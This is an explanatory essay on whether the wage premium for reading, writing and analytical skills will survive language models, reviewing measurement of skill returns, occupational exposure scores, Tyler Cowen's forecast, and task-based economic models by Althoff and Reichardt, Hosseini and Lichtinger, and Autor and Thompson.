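# Will reading, writing and analytical skills keep their wage premium as language models automate cognitive work?

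## What the wage premium is and how it is measured

A wage premium is the extra pay that workers with a skill or qualification earn over similar workers without it. People who read, write and analyse well have earned one in most rich countries for decades. Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the work that uses these skills, and economists disagree about how this will affect the premium. They disagree partly because people use "premium" to mean at least three different quantities.

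The return to tested literacy is how much more people earn when they score higher on a reading test. For periods before such tests, historians use signature literacy, which is whether a person signed a document or made a mark instead. The college wage premium is the pay gap between workers with at least a bachelor's degree and a stated comparison group without one, often people whose schooling ended with high school. Another measure is the pay of jobs that mainly involve working with text, such as paralegal work or market research, regardless of who holds them.

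Educational qualifications are a rough guide to tested skill. In the American study *Skills and Earnings in the Full-Time Labor Market*, about 30% of people with a bachelor's degree had low numeracy. *What is the economic value of literacy and numeracy?*, an evidence review from IZA World of Labor, reports that 62% of Americans at the lowest level of basic skills had finished upper secondary school.

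Having a skill also differs from using it at work. *Skills, Skill Use at Work, and Earnings of American Workers* (Fogg, Harrington and colleagues, 2022) uses survey answers collected from 6,497 people between 2012 and 2017 about how often they read memos, manuals, journal articles, invoices and similar documents in their jobs. Those who read least at work earned less than half as much a month as those who read most. Schooling, occupation and hours account for some of that gap, but among workers with the same tested literacy and in the same broad occupation, those who read more on the job still tended to earn more. In the paper's example, a college graduate who works as a barista is likely to earn a barista's wage. Language models could therefore lower copywriters' pay without changing the college wage premium, provided that the copywriters with degrees found other college-level jobs.

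### Why a skill pays

Woessmann's *Skills and Earnings* (2024) sets out the standard account, human capital theory, in which skills let people do a task faster or better, or do tasks they otherwise could not, and employers pay for the extra output. A paralegal who reads contracts quickly and misses fewer clauses is worth more to a law firm.

Employers pay extra for expertise, meaning an ability that a task requires and few workers have. Nearly every office job requires reading emails, but nobody gets a raise for it because nearly every applicant can do it. IZA World of Labor finds that the premium for basic skills is generally lower in countries where more workers have them. If every worker acquired these skills, they probably wouldn't all earn today's premium.

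A skill can also raise wages because of what it reveals. A signal is something that takes effort or money to produce and from which an employer can infer a quality it cannot see directly. A well-written application may work this way if careful people write better ones. A status marker is a trait that shows membership of a higher social group, whether or not it makes anyone more productive. The distinction matters for forecasts because a premium based on output can survive machine writing if people produce more with the machine's help. But careless applicants can now send polished letters too, so a premium based on a signal can disappear even if nobody's work has changed.

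### Supply, demand and the college wage premium

For the scarcity part of the story economists have a workhorse model, in which education and technology run a race: schools supply skilled workers and new technology raises the demand for them. Woessmann traces it to Jan Tinbergen in the 1970s and to later work by Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz. The model divides workers into two groups, college graduates and everyone else, and assumes that employers hire from each group until one more hour of its work is worth exactly what it costs. The result is a single equation:

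ln(college wage / other wage) = (1/σ) × [relative demand − ln(relative supply)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The college wage and the other wage are the average pay of graduates and of other workers. Relative supply is the amount of graduate labour divided by the amount of other labour. Relative demand is how much employers want graduates compared with other workers at given wages, measured on the same logarithmic scale. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily employers replace one kind of worker with the other when relative pay changes. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in graduates' relative pay leads employers to cut the ratio of graduates to other workers by about 2%.

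The left-hand side is measured in log points, which are differences in the logarithm of pay. Small gaps in log points are nearly the same as percentages, so 0.05 log points is about 5% more pay. Larger gaps can be converted to percentages by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of the gap and subtracting 1, so a gap of 0.626 means about 87% more pay. The advantage of log points is that the size of the gap doesn't depend on whose pay is the base. If a graduate earns 87% more than a neighbour, the neighbour earns 47% less than the graduate, but the gap is 0.626 log points in both comparisons.

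Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy has one graduate for every two other workers, so relative supply is 0.5 and its logarithm is −0.693. If relative demand is 0.5 and σ is 2, the bracket is 0.5 + 0.693 = 1.193. Half of that is 0.597 log points, which means graduates earn about 82% more than other workers. If universities then expand until there are eight graduates for every ten other workers, while relative demand stays at 0.5, the logarithm of relative supply rises to −0.223 and the bracket falls to 0.723. The premium falls to 0.36 log points, or about 44%.

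A fall in relative demand can lower the premium by the same amount. If relative supply stays at 0.5 and relative demand drops from 0.5 to 0.03, the bracket is again 0.723 and the premium is again 44%. Demand might drop this way because of deskilling, which is technological change that lets less skilled workers do what skilled workers did. The premium alone therefore doesn't show whether supply or demand caused a fall, including the fall in the college wage premium since 2022. Researchers can count graduates, but they can't measure relative demand directly. They infer it as what remains after they have measured wages and supply and chosen a value for σ. The effect of demand on the premium also depends on σ. With a σ of 4, the same drop in demand would have lowered the premium by 0.12 log points instead of 0.24.

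A weakness of the model for this question is that it groups literature graduates with engineers and doesn't measure how well anyone reads. Woessmann complains that research on pay has mostly relied on degrees, even though the theory behind it is about skills.

### What tested reading earns

The largest source on skills and pay is the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has run twice. It tests adults in literacy, numeracy and problem solving and asks what they earn. The average literacy score in the 2023 round was 260 points, with a standard deviation of 55, according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. Most estimates of the wage premium for skills measure skill in standard deviations. A standard deviation shows how spread out the scores are, and a person who moves up by one from the middle of the distribution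 reaches about the 84th percentile.

In the OECD's *Outcomes of investment in skills*, one standard deviation more numeracy goes with 9% higher wages, and one standard deviation more years of education with 16%. IZA World of Labor gives 20% for numeracy from the same survey programme, with nearly 37% in Chile and less than 15% in eight countries. The two numeracy figures differ mainly because of how they treat schooling. *Unequal Skills Unequal Lives* (Meierkord 2025) presents the OECD's estimates as effects over and above formal education, meaning that they compare people who spent equally long in school. The 20% isn't adjusted for schooling. Woessmann argues against the adjustment because people get some of their skills in school, so holding education constant removes part of what one wants to measure. That seems right if the aim is to measure the total payoff to skill. But the larger figure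 also includes anything a diploma earns as a signal, which could be a good deal for reading and writing.

Both figures are for numeracy and may not apply to reading. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so a premium estimated from one score alone includes some of the premium for the other skill. Delaney and Devereux (2026) note in *The Math-Verbal Divide* that when researchers analyzed literacy and numeracy together, using the first round of the OECD survey, numeracy had the larger effect.

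In American data, people who score one standard deviation higher in reading earn 2–5% *less* than others with the same mathematics scores. Sanders (2014), in *Reading Skills and Earnings*, calls this the reading penalty. The 2–5% range is from a later version of the work, which Delaney and Devereux cite, but the 2014 version best shows where the result comes from. In 1980 a national sample of Americans, most of them in their late teens or early twenties, took ten short tests written for military recruits, including a 13-minute test of reading comprehension. Among white men who never served, those one standard deviation above average in reading went on to earn 13% more. But when Sanders compared men with the same scores on all the other tests, the better readers earned 1.5% less.

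The penalty hardly shrank when Sanders compared men in the same occupations, so the "starving artist" explanation, that good readers like low-paid work, fits poorly. The "bad sign" explanation is that, between two people with equal scores on everything else, the better reader may tend to lack some useful quality that the battery did not test. The penalty was largest in jobs full of organisational tasks, which led Sanders to suspect weaker organisational skills. Delaney and Devereux report that the later version points to interpersonal skills instead, so the data do not seem to identify the missing quality. The battery also had a separate vocabulary test. Holding that score constant removes much of what most people mean by reading ability, and the penalty applies only to what is left, so it is not evidence that learning to read better lowers anyone's pay.

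British estimates are more favourable to reading. Among people born in 1970, one standard deviation more literacy was associated with about 14% higher earnings at age 34, compared with 11% for numeracy. According to IZA World of Labor, this estimate accounts for cognitive tests taken between the ages of five and seven, so it doesn't only reflect bright children becoming well-paid adults. But the literacy scores date from adulthood, and a decade of office work may well have improved them. Crawford and Cribb (2015), in *The link between childhood reading skills and adult outcomes*, avoid that problem by using reading scores from age 10 in the same cohort, and they also find that better readers earn higher wages as adults. An earlier paper by the same pair put mathematics ahead of reading, so the ranking of the two skills depends on the study, even within one cohort.

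Delaney and Devereux have much the best data for settling it: exam results and tax records for about 1.25 million people who sat their school exams at 16 in England between 2002 and 2004. They use scores from age 11 to correct for the fact that any single exam is a noisy measure. At ages 30 to 34, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile goes with 29% higher earnings for mathematics and 14% for English. (This 14% is not the same as the cohort's 14%. On a bell curve the distance between those percentiles is about 1.35 standard deviations, which makes the English figure roughly 10% per standard deviation.)

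Delaney and Devereux also show how the earnings gap between mathematics and verbal skills arises. Strong verbal skills predict going to university, finishing, and staying on for a postgraduate degree more strongly than mathematics skills do. But strong readers tend to choose subjects that pay less, which largely offsets the gain from their extra education. When they compare people who studied the same field, much of the earnings advantage of mathematics disappears. This helps explain why studies that adjust for education in different ways can reach such different estimates of the wage premium for reading.

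*The Anatomy of a High-Return Question* (Moreno-Medina, Nielsen and Rodriguez, 2026) links Texas students' answers to individual questions on state tests from 1996 to 2002 with their pay at about age 25. It defines the price of a question as the expected difference in pay between students who got it right and those who got it wrong, holding their other answers fixed. On average, students who answered a question correctly later earned about 28% more. With the other answers fixed, the difference shrinks to about 1%.

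They then matched the questions to 613 skills from a widely used American school curriculum and ranked the skills by price. Mathematics skills rank highest, and the best-paid reading skill, comparing how texts are structured, ranks 122nd. The reading skills near the top mostly involve finding the main idea or summarising, and those at the bottom involve word meaning, word choice and tone. The ranking of questions by their raw pay gaps is nearly the same at 30 or 35 as at 25, when many strong readers are still in or just out of graduate school.

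The tests were simple, with about 80% of answers correct, so they cannot distinguish a competent reader from an exceptional one. A question can also predict earnings without testing a skill that employers pay for. For example, the mathematics skills most strongly associated with earnings were procedural, and software could already handle procedures of that kind by 2010. Moreno-Medina and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that children who master procedures early may go on to learn the skills that employers do pay for.

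The same doubt applies to all these estimates to some degree. IZA World of Labor concludes that, on balance, better literacy and numeracy do cause higher wages. Watts, who studies how school achievement relates to later earnings, is more cautious, noting that most earlier work adjusted for only a few family and demographic characteristics. The evidence suggests that good readers earn noticeably more, but that much of the difference comes from their schooling and other abilities. The part due to reading alone seems modest in Britain and hard to find in the United States. Most of these tests also measure reading rather than writing, so the separate wage premium for writing well is largely unknown.

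### How researchers score exposure to language models

To connect pay with language models, researchers score each occupation's exposure, meaning the share of its tasks that a language model could do or speed up. Most later work relies on the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study led from OpenAI. It uses O*NET, a US government database that breaks about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 separately labelled each task. E1 means that a chatbot alone could at least halve the time the task takes without loss of quality. E2 means that doing so would need extra software built on top of the model. E0 covers all other tasks.

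Each occupation gets three scores. Alpha counts only E1 tasks; beta, the one most people quote, also counts E2 tasks at half weight; and zeta counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. A hypothetical copy editor with ten equally important tasks (four E1, four E2 and two E0) would score 0.4 on alpha, 0.6 on beta and 0.8 on zeta. By the beta measure, about 19% of American workers were in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed.

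Exposure in this sense is concentrated in educated work. Eloundou and colleagues found that it rises with wages, and that occupations in which writing or programming matters more score higher, while those that depend on science and critical thinking score lower. No workers in jobs that need the least preparation were in occupations more than half exposed, compared with 34.5% at the second-highest of five preparation levels and about 26% at the highest. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven measures, including an older one by the economist Michael Webb, who extracted verb-noun pairs from AI patent filings and looked for the same pairs in descriptions of what workers do. Webb's measure predates ChatGPT and uses no judgment about language models, but it also peaks among well-paid jobs.

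The scores can't support a forecast that well-paid text work will lose its premium, because Eloundou and colleagues deliberately left open whether exposure helps workers or replaces them. If a paralegal can prepare a filing in half the time, a law firm might employ fewer paralegals, or it might take on cases that used to cost too much to pursue. Relative demand in the supply-and-demand equation could therefore rise or fall.

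The scores also depend heavily on choices that no data can settle. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the 2023 scores with different weights on the E2 tasks. The number of Americans working in occupations that are more than half exposed rose from 5.5 million with no weight on those tasks to 74.1 million with full weight. When they re-scored every task with newer models and more context about the job, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes another replication, in which researchers applied the 2023 rubric with three newer models and got average exposure levels that differed by a factor of 3.6.

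Different measures broadly agree, but mostly because they all separate desk work from physical work. Across all tasks, the scores in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) correlate at about 0.91 with the 2023 scores. Among the tasks left after physical work is screened out, the correlation is only 0.38 to 0.43. Some of that drop occurs because scores vary less within a narrower set of tasks, but the low correlation still means the measures are least reliable for comparing one kind of text work with another.

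O*NET's task descriptions also mostly miss tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. They do fairly well at capturing work based on codified knowledge, which can be written down and taught from text. Eloundou and colleagues conceded that if occupations do not break down into tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". As a sign of this problem, Lund and colleagues point to the replication with newer models, in which the models' assessments differed most for supervisory roles and for jobs that mix thinking with physical work.

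## The case that the premium will fall

In a January 2024 Bloomberg column, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, predicted that AI could limit "the status and earnings" of what he called the wordcel class. "Wordcel" is internet slang for someone whose main talent is handling language. He posted part of the column on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *What are the actual dangers of advanced AI?* (2024). He argued that AI can improve almost any text, so writing well would be worth less within five years. He expected speaking several languages, another mark of an educated person, to lose value too.

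Cowen thinks this would reverse a centuries-old pattern. He argued that Western societies have long given high status to "ideas people", and that the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions extended their influence. He could easily imagine a world, less than 20 years away, in which a skilled carpenter seems to have better prospects than "an articulate lawyer". He didn't say how likely that world was, or how far lawyers' pay would have to fall.

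In a speech reported in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Cowen predicted that the losers would include Manhattan lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners, who had spent decades collecting elite credentials. He expected the winners to be people who take the initiative and work out how to use AI, including immigrants and workers in poorer countries. "The egghead class, I think, will take a tumble in status," he said. He does not expect mass unemployment, but on EconTalk (2026), an economics podcast, he described how a consulting partner earning $1.4 million a year might end up earning $300,000 at an energy company in Houston.

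In the same interview Cowen predicted that AI would create more lawyers, because governments will need many new laws for AI and will want humans to draft them. That is somewhat at odds with the carpenter comparison, although there could be more lawyers who each earn less. He also said that most people may no longer need to write for its own sake but will need to think, and that he still teaches writing mainly as a way to learn to think. So his forecast is much firmer about the premium for writing than for analysis.

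In an essay responding to the 2024 column, Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer who counts himself among the wordcels, asked, "Am I practicing my handwriting in 1439?" Gutenberg was developing his press around then. Tabarrok was less sure of the answer than Cowen. He wrote that AI had so far made knowledge workers more productive, and that search engines had replaced some research skills while extending the reach of people with ideas. Scribes also found work alongside the early presses for a time before losing it.

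His comparison with farming is more worrying. Machines made each farmer far more productive, but the number of farmers dwindled, and the few who remain earn good incomes. If the same happened to writing, a small number of writers would do well and the rest would need other work, which Tabarrok suspects might be physical. He bases this on comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in what they do best relative to others, even if the others are better at everything. He argued that human bodies evolved mostly to move around in physical space, so people may keep their comparative advantage there.

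Moravec's paradox, a similar idea in AI research, is that tasks people find easy, such as crossing a cluttered room, are often hard to automate, while some tasks people find hard are easy for computers. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) bases its measure of exposure on this paradox. Work in the physical world includes more than manual trades, however. In Marginal Revolution's *Seven ways to avoid losing your job to AI* (2026), Cowen advises readers to run experiments and gather data, for example by testing battery designs or teaching methods, because he doubts that robots will do most of this soon. He told EconTalk that he now does more podcasts and personal appearances because AI competes with his writing.

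### How a language model could lower the pay of good writers

The exposure scores don't show whether demand for text workers will rise or fall. People who expect it to fall base their argument on supply. Much of what a junior analyst or a copywriter knows is codified knowledge, and language models have learned a great deal of it from text. Once a firm can buy that knowledge by subscription, it has less reason to pay extra for a person who has it. In the supply-and-demand equation, the effect on pay resembles that of a sudden rise in the number of graduates, except that the models are cheap and can do only part of the job.

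Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, said in the autumn of 2026 that, given a choice between 20 council staff who all had or were working towards economics doctorates and the AI systems of the day, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". Many friends and former colleagues objected. Furman (2026) defends the view in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, but he thinks AI can replace the junior analyst more easily than the person who runs the council. If he is right, the premium for analytical skill could fall first for people at the start of their careers, who also learn the work by doing it.

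In most experiments so far, access to a model has also helped weaker workers more than stronger ones, which narrows the gap in output between a good writer and a poor one. An employer who pays for output then has less reason to pay the good writer extra.

Language models can also lower pay without replacing anyone, by letting more people do work that once required scarce skills. This is called deskilling. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, give the example of paralegals who use AI to produce parts of documents that once required an attorney. Even if the law firm needs as many documents as before and each is worth as much to its clients, attorneys lose some of the extra pay that came from being scarce, because more people can now produce the documents.

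Early evidence from freelance markets fits this account. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that generative AI has generally reduced demand or earnings in freelance writing and translation. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* cites a 2% drop in orders and a 5% drop in pay for workers in the most affected occupations. Neither figure shows whether clients replaced writers with a chatbot or hired from a larger pool of human competitors.

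*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) tries to separate the two. It attributes lower pay for skilled workers partly to less-skilled workers taking over their tasks and partly to crowding, in which more people seek the same jobs than employers need. Direct tests of each channel gave estimates in the expected direction, but with p-values of 0.18 and 0.44. Chance alone could easily produce such results, so the Beijing data are weak evidence for either channel.

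### Althoff and Reichardt's model

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) quantifies this reasoning with a model that treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks and gives each worker five skills: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. Each task requires some level of each skill, on a scale from 1 to 7. For reading, a 4 is enough to understand an email from management about new personnel policies, and a 6 to read a journal article on surgical procedures.

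AI can change a task in three ways. It *augments* a task when it raises the hourly output of everyone who does it by the same proportion. It *automates* a task when software does it instead and workers spend their time on the rest of the job. It *simplifies* a task when it lowers the skill required to do it.

Simplification helps some workers more than others because people who lack the required skill are less productive. The model multiplies a worker's output in a task by

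exp(−0.044 × shortfall²)

where exp means e raised to the power in brackets, and the shortfall is how many points the worker's skill falls below the requirement. It is zero for anyone who meets the requirement. The formula adds up the squared shortfalls if someone lacks several skills. A worker who is one point short in verbal skill produces about 4% less than a qualified one, and a worker who is two points short about 16% less. Suppose AI lowers the verbal requirement for drafting a report from 5 to 4. Someone with a skill of 3 goes from 84% of full output to 96%, a gain of about 14%, while someone with a skill of 5 gains nothing. The better writer still produces more, because the model also gives skilled people an advantage in every task, but the lead is smaller.

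Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model from the careers of Americans who took the same military tests that Sanders used, so its measure of verbal skill covers reading and vocabulary but not writing. Even before AI, a 1% rise in verbal skill raises output by about 0.36%, compared with 0.79% for mathematical skill. To predict what AI will change, they used language models to rate every task in O*NET. Writing was among the skills whose requirements fell most in these ratings, and equipment repair was among those whose requirements fell least.

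They ran the model under three scenarios taken from a forecasting study:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and completes half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI completes almost all freelance software jobs that take five days.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses all paralegals and clerical workers and can write books of Pulitzer Prize quality.

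In June 2026 they considered the slow scenario closest to what AI could already do.

Their main measure of inequality is the 90–10 ratio, which is pay at the 90th percentile divided by pay at the 10th. It falls by 13% in the slow scenario, 24% in the moderate one and 33% in the rapid one. But average wages rise by 27.6% in the moderate scenario. Most of the gains go to people near the bottom, and pay at the 99th percentile barely changes.

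The premium can therefore shrink while almost everyone's pay rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker near the bottom earns $20 an hour and one near the top earns $60, so the ratio is 3. If their pay rises to $28 and $64, the ratio drops by 24%, to about 2.3. Cowen's consulting partner loses most of an income, but the premium also falls if graduates' salaries keep growing, only more slowly than other people's.

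Without simplification, inequality in this model would rise slightly instead of falling. When each operates alone, augmentation raises average wages by 22%, automation raises them by 8%, and simplification lowers them by 3%. Simplification lowers wages because workers in the model learn by doing tasks slightly beyond their current ability, so easier tasks teach them less. Average verbal skill drops from 3.58 to 3.34 points, the largest fall among the five skills.

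Verbal skill also loses more of its value than any other skill, as Cowen would expect, but the loss is small. Althoff and Reichardt express each new worker's gain from AI as an equivalent permanent pay rise, which is about 0.8 percentage points smaller for each extra point of verbal skill. They estimate that nearly all new workers are within half a point of the average, so AI reduces a strong reader's advantage over a weak one by less than a percentage point. The model is better evidence that pay gaps will narrow overall than that verbal skill will lose most of its premium.

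Its results for occupations bear more directly on the comparison between carpenters and lawyers. In the moderate scenario, construction trades rank seventh of 93 occupational groups by growth in total pay, while lawyers and judges rank twelfth from the bottom. Legal support workers, who include paralegals, rank even lower. Total pay depends on how many people do a job as well as on what each earns, so the ranking doesn't show that carpenters would overtake lawyers. For the group that includes management consultants, the model predicts slightly fewer jobs and flat wages, while the average worker's pay rises by more than a quarter.

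### What happens when twice as many people can do a writing job

An example with invented wages shows how much the premium depends on customers. Suppose 1,000 people in a city can write grant applications to a professional standard. They earn $40 an hour, while similar workers in other office jobs earn $25, so the premium is 60%. A language model then simplifies the work so that another 1,000 people can do it equally well, and these people all leave their $25-an-hour jobs to do it.

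Pay in the occupation now depends on how many more applications customers buy as the price falls. Hosseini and Lichtinger's model implies this formula:

new wage ÷ old wage = (output per writer)^(1 − 1/σ) × (number of writers)^(−1/σ)

Output per writer and the number of writers are both expressed as multiples of their old levels. σ is again an elasticity of substitution, but here it measures how easily customers replace one occupation's output with another's. Althoff and Reichardt set it at 1.57, midway between two earlier estimates. If the number of writers doubles and each produces as much as before, the wage falls to 2^(−1/1.57), or 0.64, of its old level. The new wage is about $26 an hour, and the premium falls from 60% to 3%. If only half of the newly able people switch jobs, the wage is about $31 and the premium is 24%.

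The model would probably also make each writer faster. If each produces 30% more, the wage with 2,000 writers is about $28. The wage would return to $40 only if each writer produced 3.4 times as much as before.

These results depend heavily on σ. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that an earlier study of expertise set it at 4, which means customers readily buy more of whatever becomes cheaper. With that value, doubling the number of writers reduces the wage only to about $34. If each writer also produces 30% more, the wage rises to about $41, slightly above where it started. If σ is below 1, raising each writer's output also lowers pay, much as in Tabarrok's farming example, where people didn't want enough extra food to keep all the farmers employed.

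### Which assumptions are in dispute

Hosseini and Lichtinger weigh AI's effect on productivity against its effect on the scarcity of skilled workers, and in their calculations the productivity effect is larger. Lower entry barriers narrow the pay gaps between occupations, but AI saves more time in occupations that require more expertise, which widens the gaps by more. Lower barriers also let few new workers into the top occupations, because few are close to qualifying. Althoff and Reichardt, by contrast, find that productivity gains are spread fairly evenly across the wage distribution.

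Hosseini and Lichtinger compare pay between occupations, while Althoff and Reichardt also count differences within them. Weak copywriters could catch up with strong ones in pay while lawyers pull further ahead of cleaners. In that case the return to tested literacy could fall while the college wage premium rises. So the papers' disagreement matters more for the college wage premium than for the premium a good writer earns over a poor one in the same job.

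How widely AI simplifies work is also uncertain. Althoff and Reichardt checked their ratings against job advertisements, using the frequency of specialist vocabulary to measure required expertise. In occupations where they predicted more simplification, this measure followed the same trend as in other occupations before 2022 and then fell. By early 2026, it had fallen by an extra 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of predicted simplification. This is the best evidence for the mechanism so far, although employers can change how they write advertisements without changing the work. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* reports simpler requirements only in jobs prone to automation. In jobs prone to augmentation, both demand and the complexity of the required skills increased.

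The case also depends on weaker workers using the technology, and so far they have been slower to adopt it. When Althoff and Reichardt add adoption costs, estimated from American survey data collected in 2024, the 90–10 ratio in the moderate scenario still falls, by 15% instead of 24%, but average wages rise by only 0.3% instead of 27.6%. They expect these costs to decline as the technology matures. Until then, a smaller premium looks like a considerably safer prediction than higher average pay.

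Newcomers must also be able to enter the occupations that AI makes easier. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, changing occupation costs a worker the equivalent of 29% of a year's pay, whichever occupations are involved. Real barriers vary. A paralegal who can draft an excellent brief with AI still can't practise law without a licence. Hosseini and Lichtinger let the cost of retraining differ between each pair of occupations, and find that lower barriers alone would reduce inequality between occupations by about 9% in the long run, with roughly 80% of that effect within nine years. Althoff and Reichardt's model also leaves out unemployment, so everyone who leaves a shrinking office occupation finds other work.

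Finally, Cowen's carpenter does well only if physical work stays hard to automate. If robots improve as quickly as chatbots have, carpenters will face the same kind of competition as lawyers. In the moderate scenario robots wash dishes as quickly as people do, and in the rapid one they can help in any home or factory. But Althoff and Reichardt asked their language models what *generative AI* would do to each task, so their estimates probably understate what robots could do to construction and cleaning jobs.

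## The case that the premium will last or move to judgment

Earlier computers also took over work that required education, yet the pay of educated people rose. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, the MIT economist David Autor (2024) argues that this happened because computers made information easy to get, so doctors, lawyers and managers spent less time finding it and more time deciding what to do with it. Their decisions improved and became worth more. Meanwhile, software replaced many of the typists, bookkeepers and clerks who used to supply the information.

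If language models automate drafting and summarising as earlier software automated filing, the premium could move from people who write good memos to people who can tell whether to act on them. Autor calls this second ability expert judgment, meaning the ability to adapt general procedures to particular cases, such as choosing a treatment for an individual cancer patient.

### Why automation can raise pay

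Accounting clerks and stock clerks both lost many routine tasks to computers after 1980, with opposite results. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, give these American figures, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation:

| | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Stock clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

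Their explanation is that computers took over the easier part of accounting clerks' work and the harder part of stock clerks' work. Accounting clerks stopped doing basic bookkeeping but kept the problem-solving, which takes training. Stock clerks no longer did tasks such as computing prices and compiling inventories, and were left with counting, stocking and weighing.

The model behind this ranks all tasks by the expertise they require, and workers can do only tasks up to their own level. Each job combines easy and hard tasks, and whoever holds it must do every task that machines don't, so the hardest remaining task determines who qualifies. When a machine takes over an easier task, pay rises because each worker gets more done but nobody new qualifies. Pay falls if the machine takes over the hardest task, because less expert people can then do the job.

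In the model, machines automate an occupation's easier tasks first, and pay keeps rising as they do. Once they automate the hardest tasks, pay drops abruptly to the level of jobs that anyone can do. A rise in lawyers' pay over the next few years would therefore fit equally well with their expertise staying valuable or being about to lose its value.

The fall in stock clerks' pay is an example of deskilling, so people on both sides of the debate can accept this model. They disagree about which tasks language models will take over. For a copywriter, writing good prose may be the hardest part of the job. A litigator also writes a lot, but the hard part may be deciding which argument will persuade a particular judge. The same language model could then lower the copywriter's pay and raise the litigator's.

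### How Autor and Thompson tested the idea

They measured expertise by how rare the words in a task's description are. Specialists tend to coin words for things they discuss often but other people seldom mention. "Elasticity" is rare and appears mostly in economics, so it indicates expertise. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it counts for less because it appears in many fields, including journalism, law and medicine. They averaged over the words in each task, and then over the tasks in each occupation, to give each occupation a score. By this measure proofreaders are at the 25th percentile of American employment and electricians at the 75th. Electricians also earned about 36% more than proofreaders, averaged over 1980 and 2018.

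Next they compared government descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018, using software that matches sentences by meaning, and sorted the tasks into those that had disappeared, survived or appeared. Proofreaders, for example, no longer place "proof and copy side by side on reading board". Losing easy tasks like this raised the occupation's average expertise.

In 2018, occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 0.31 log points more. Among occupations whose workers had similar education, the gap was about 0.17. Changes over time also followed the predicted pattern. An occupation whose tasks became more expert by one standard deviation tended to gain about 0.18 log points in pay, while a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with about 5% fewer jobs. Separately from changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both pay and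 jobs.

Because employers might have changed these jobs for reasons unrelated to computers, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if all of its routine tasks from 1977 had vanished. Relative pay later fell in occupations where this calculation predicted a loss of expertise and rose where it predicted a gain. The corresponding result for employment is less secure because it is clear only after they drop four occupations in which employment collapsed, including telephone operators.

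This is good evidence that automation affects pay in different ways, but it doesn't show that the effect is large for most workers. Changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the variation in pay growth that other factors leave unexplained. The average American worker's pay also rose by roughly a quarter over the period, so accounting clerks gained only about 10% relative to the average worker. Some of that gain may have come from less skilled clerks leaving, since Autor and Thompson's estimates aren't precise enough to separate raises from changes in who does the job.

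The measure is also weakest for managers, whose work is supposed to depend most on judgment. Their official task descriptions use vague, common words such as "prepare plans", and the managerial occupations that score higher pay slightly less.

### Whether judgment will stay scarce

Judgment will earn a premium only while few people have it. Autor compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards, who both make quick decisions to prevent collisions. Most controllers could work as crossing guards, but very few guards could direct air traffic. In 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380.

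Autor doubts that AI will leave judgment as scarce as it is now. Traditional software needs explicit rules, but AI learns from examples, so it can acquire tacit knowledge, including some of what professionals learn in years of supervised practice. He hopes that people with less training will use AI to make decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers, engineers and professors. He presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. Such a change would help the middle class but also reduce the premium for judgment.

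Michael Webb, who devised the patent-based exposure measure, described a different possibility in the interview *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss* (Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues, 2023). A senior software developer who designs a system used to need perhaps ten people to write the code. If a model writes it, the senior developer becomes far more productive, and the firm no longer needs the other ten. In this case, fewer people are paid for their judgment, but they earn more than before. Much the same happened to accounting clerks, whose pay rose while their number fell by half a million.

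Both possibilities can occur together, and Webb expects something like that in software. Neither would preserve the typical graduate's premium, because that graduate might share a small premium with many newcomers or be one of the ten. Both assume a person still makes the important decisions. If language models come to judge cases better than most professionals do, Autor and Thompson's model predicts the abrupt drop in pay.

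### When cheaper work creates more jobs

Demand for analysis could also grow as its price falls. Companies that commission one market study a year might commission five if each cost a fifth as much. If analysis still takes some human work, automation can therefore increase the total amount of that work.

Webb illustrates this with bank tellers. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers a branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened so many new branches that the total number of tellers rose. According to econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015), the number of cash machines in the United States grew from 60,000 to 352,000 between 1985 and 2002, while the number of tellers grew from 500,000 to 527,000.

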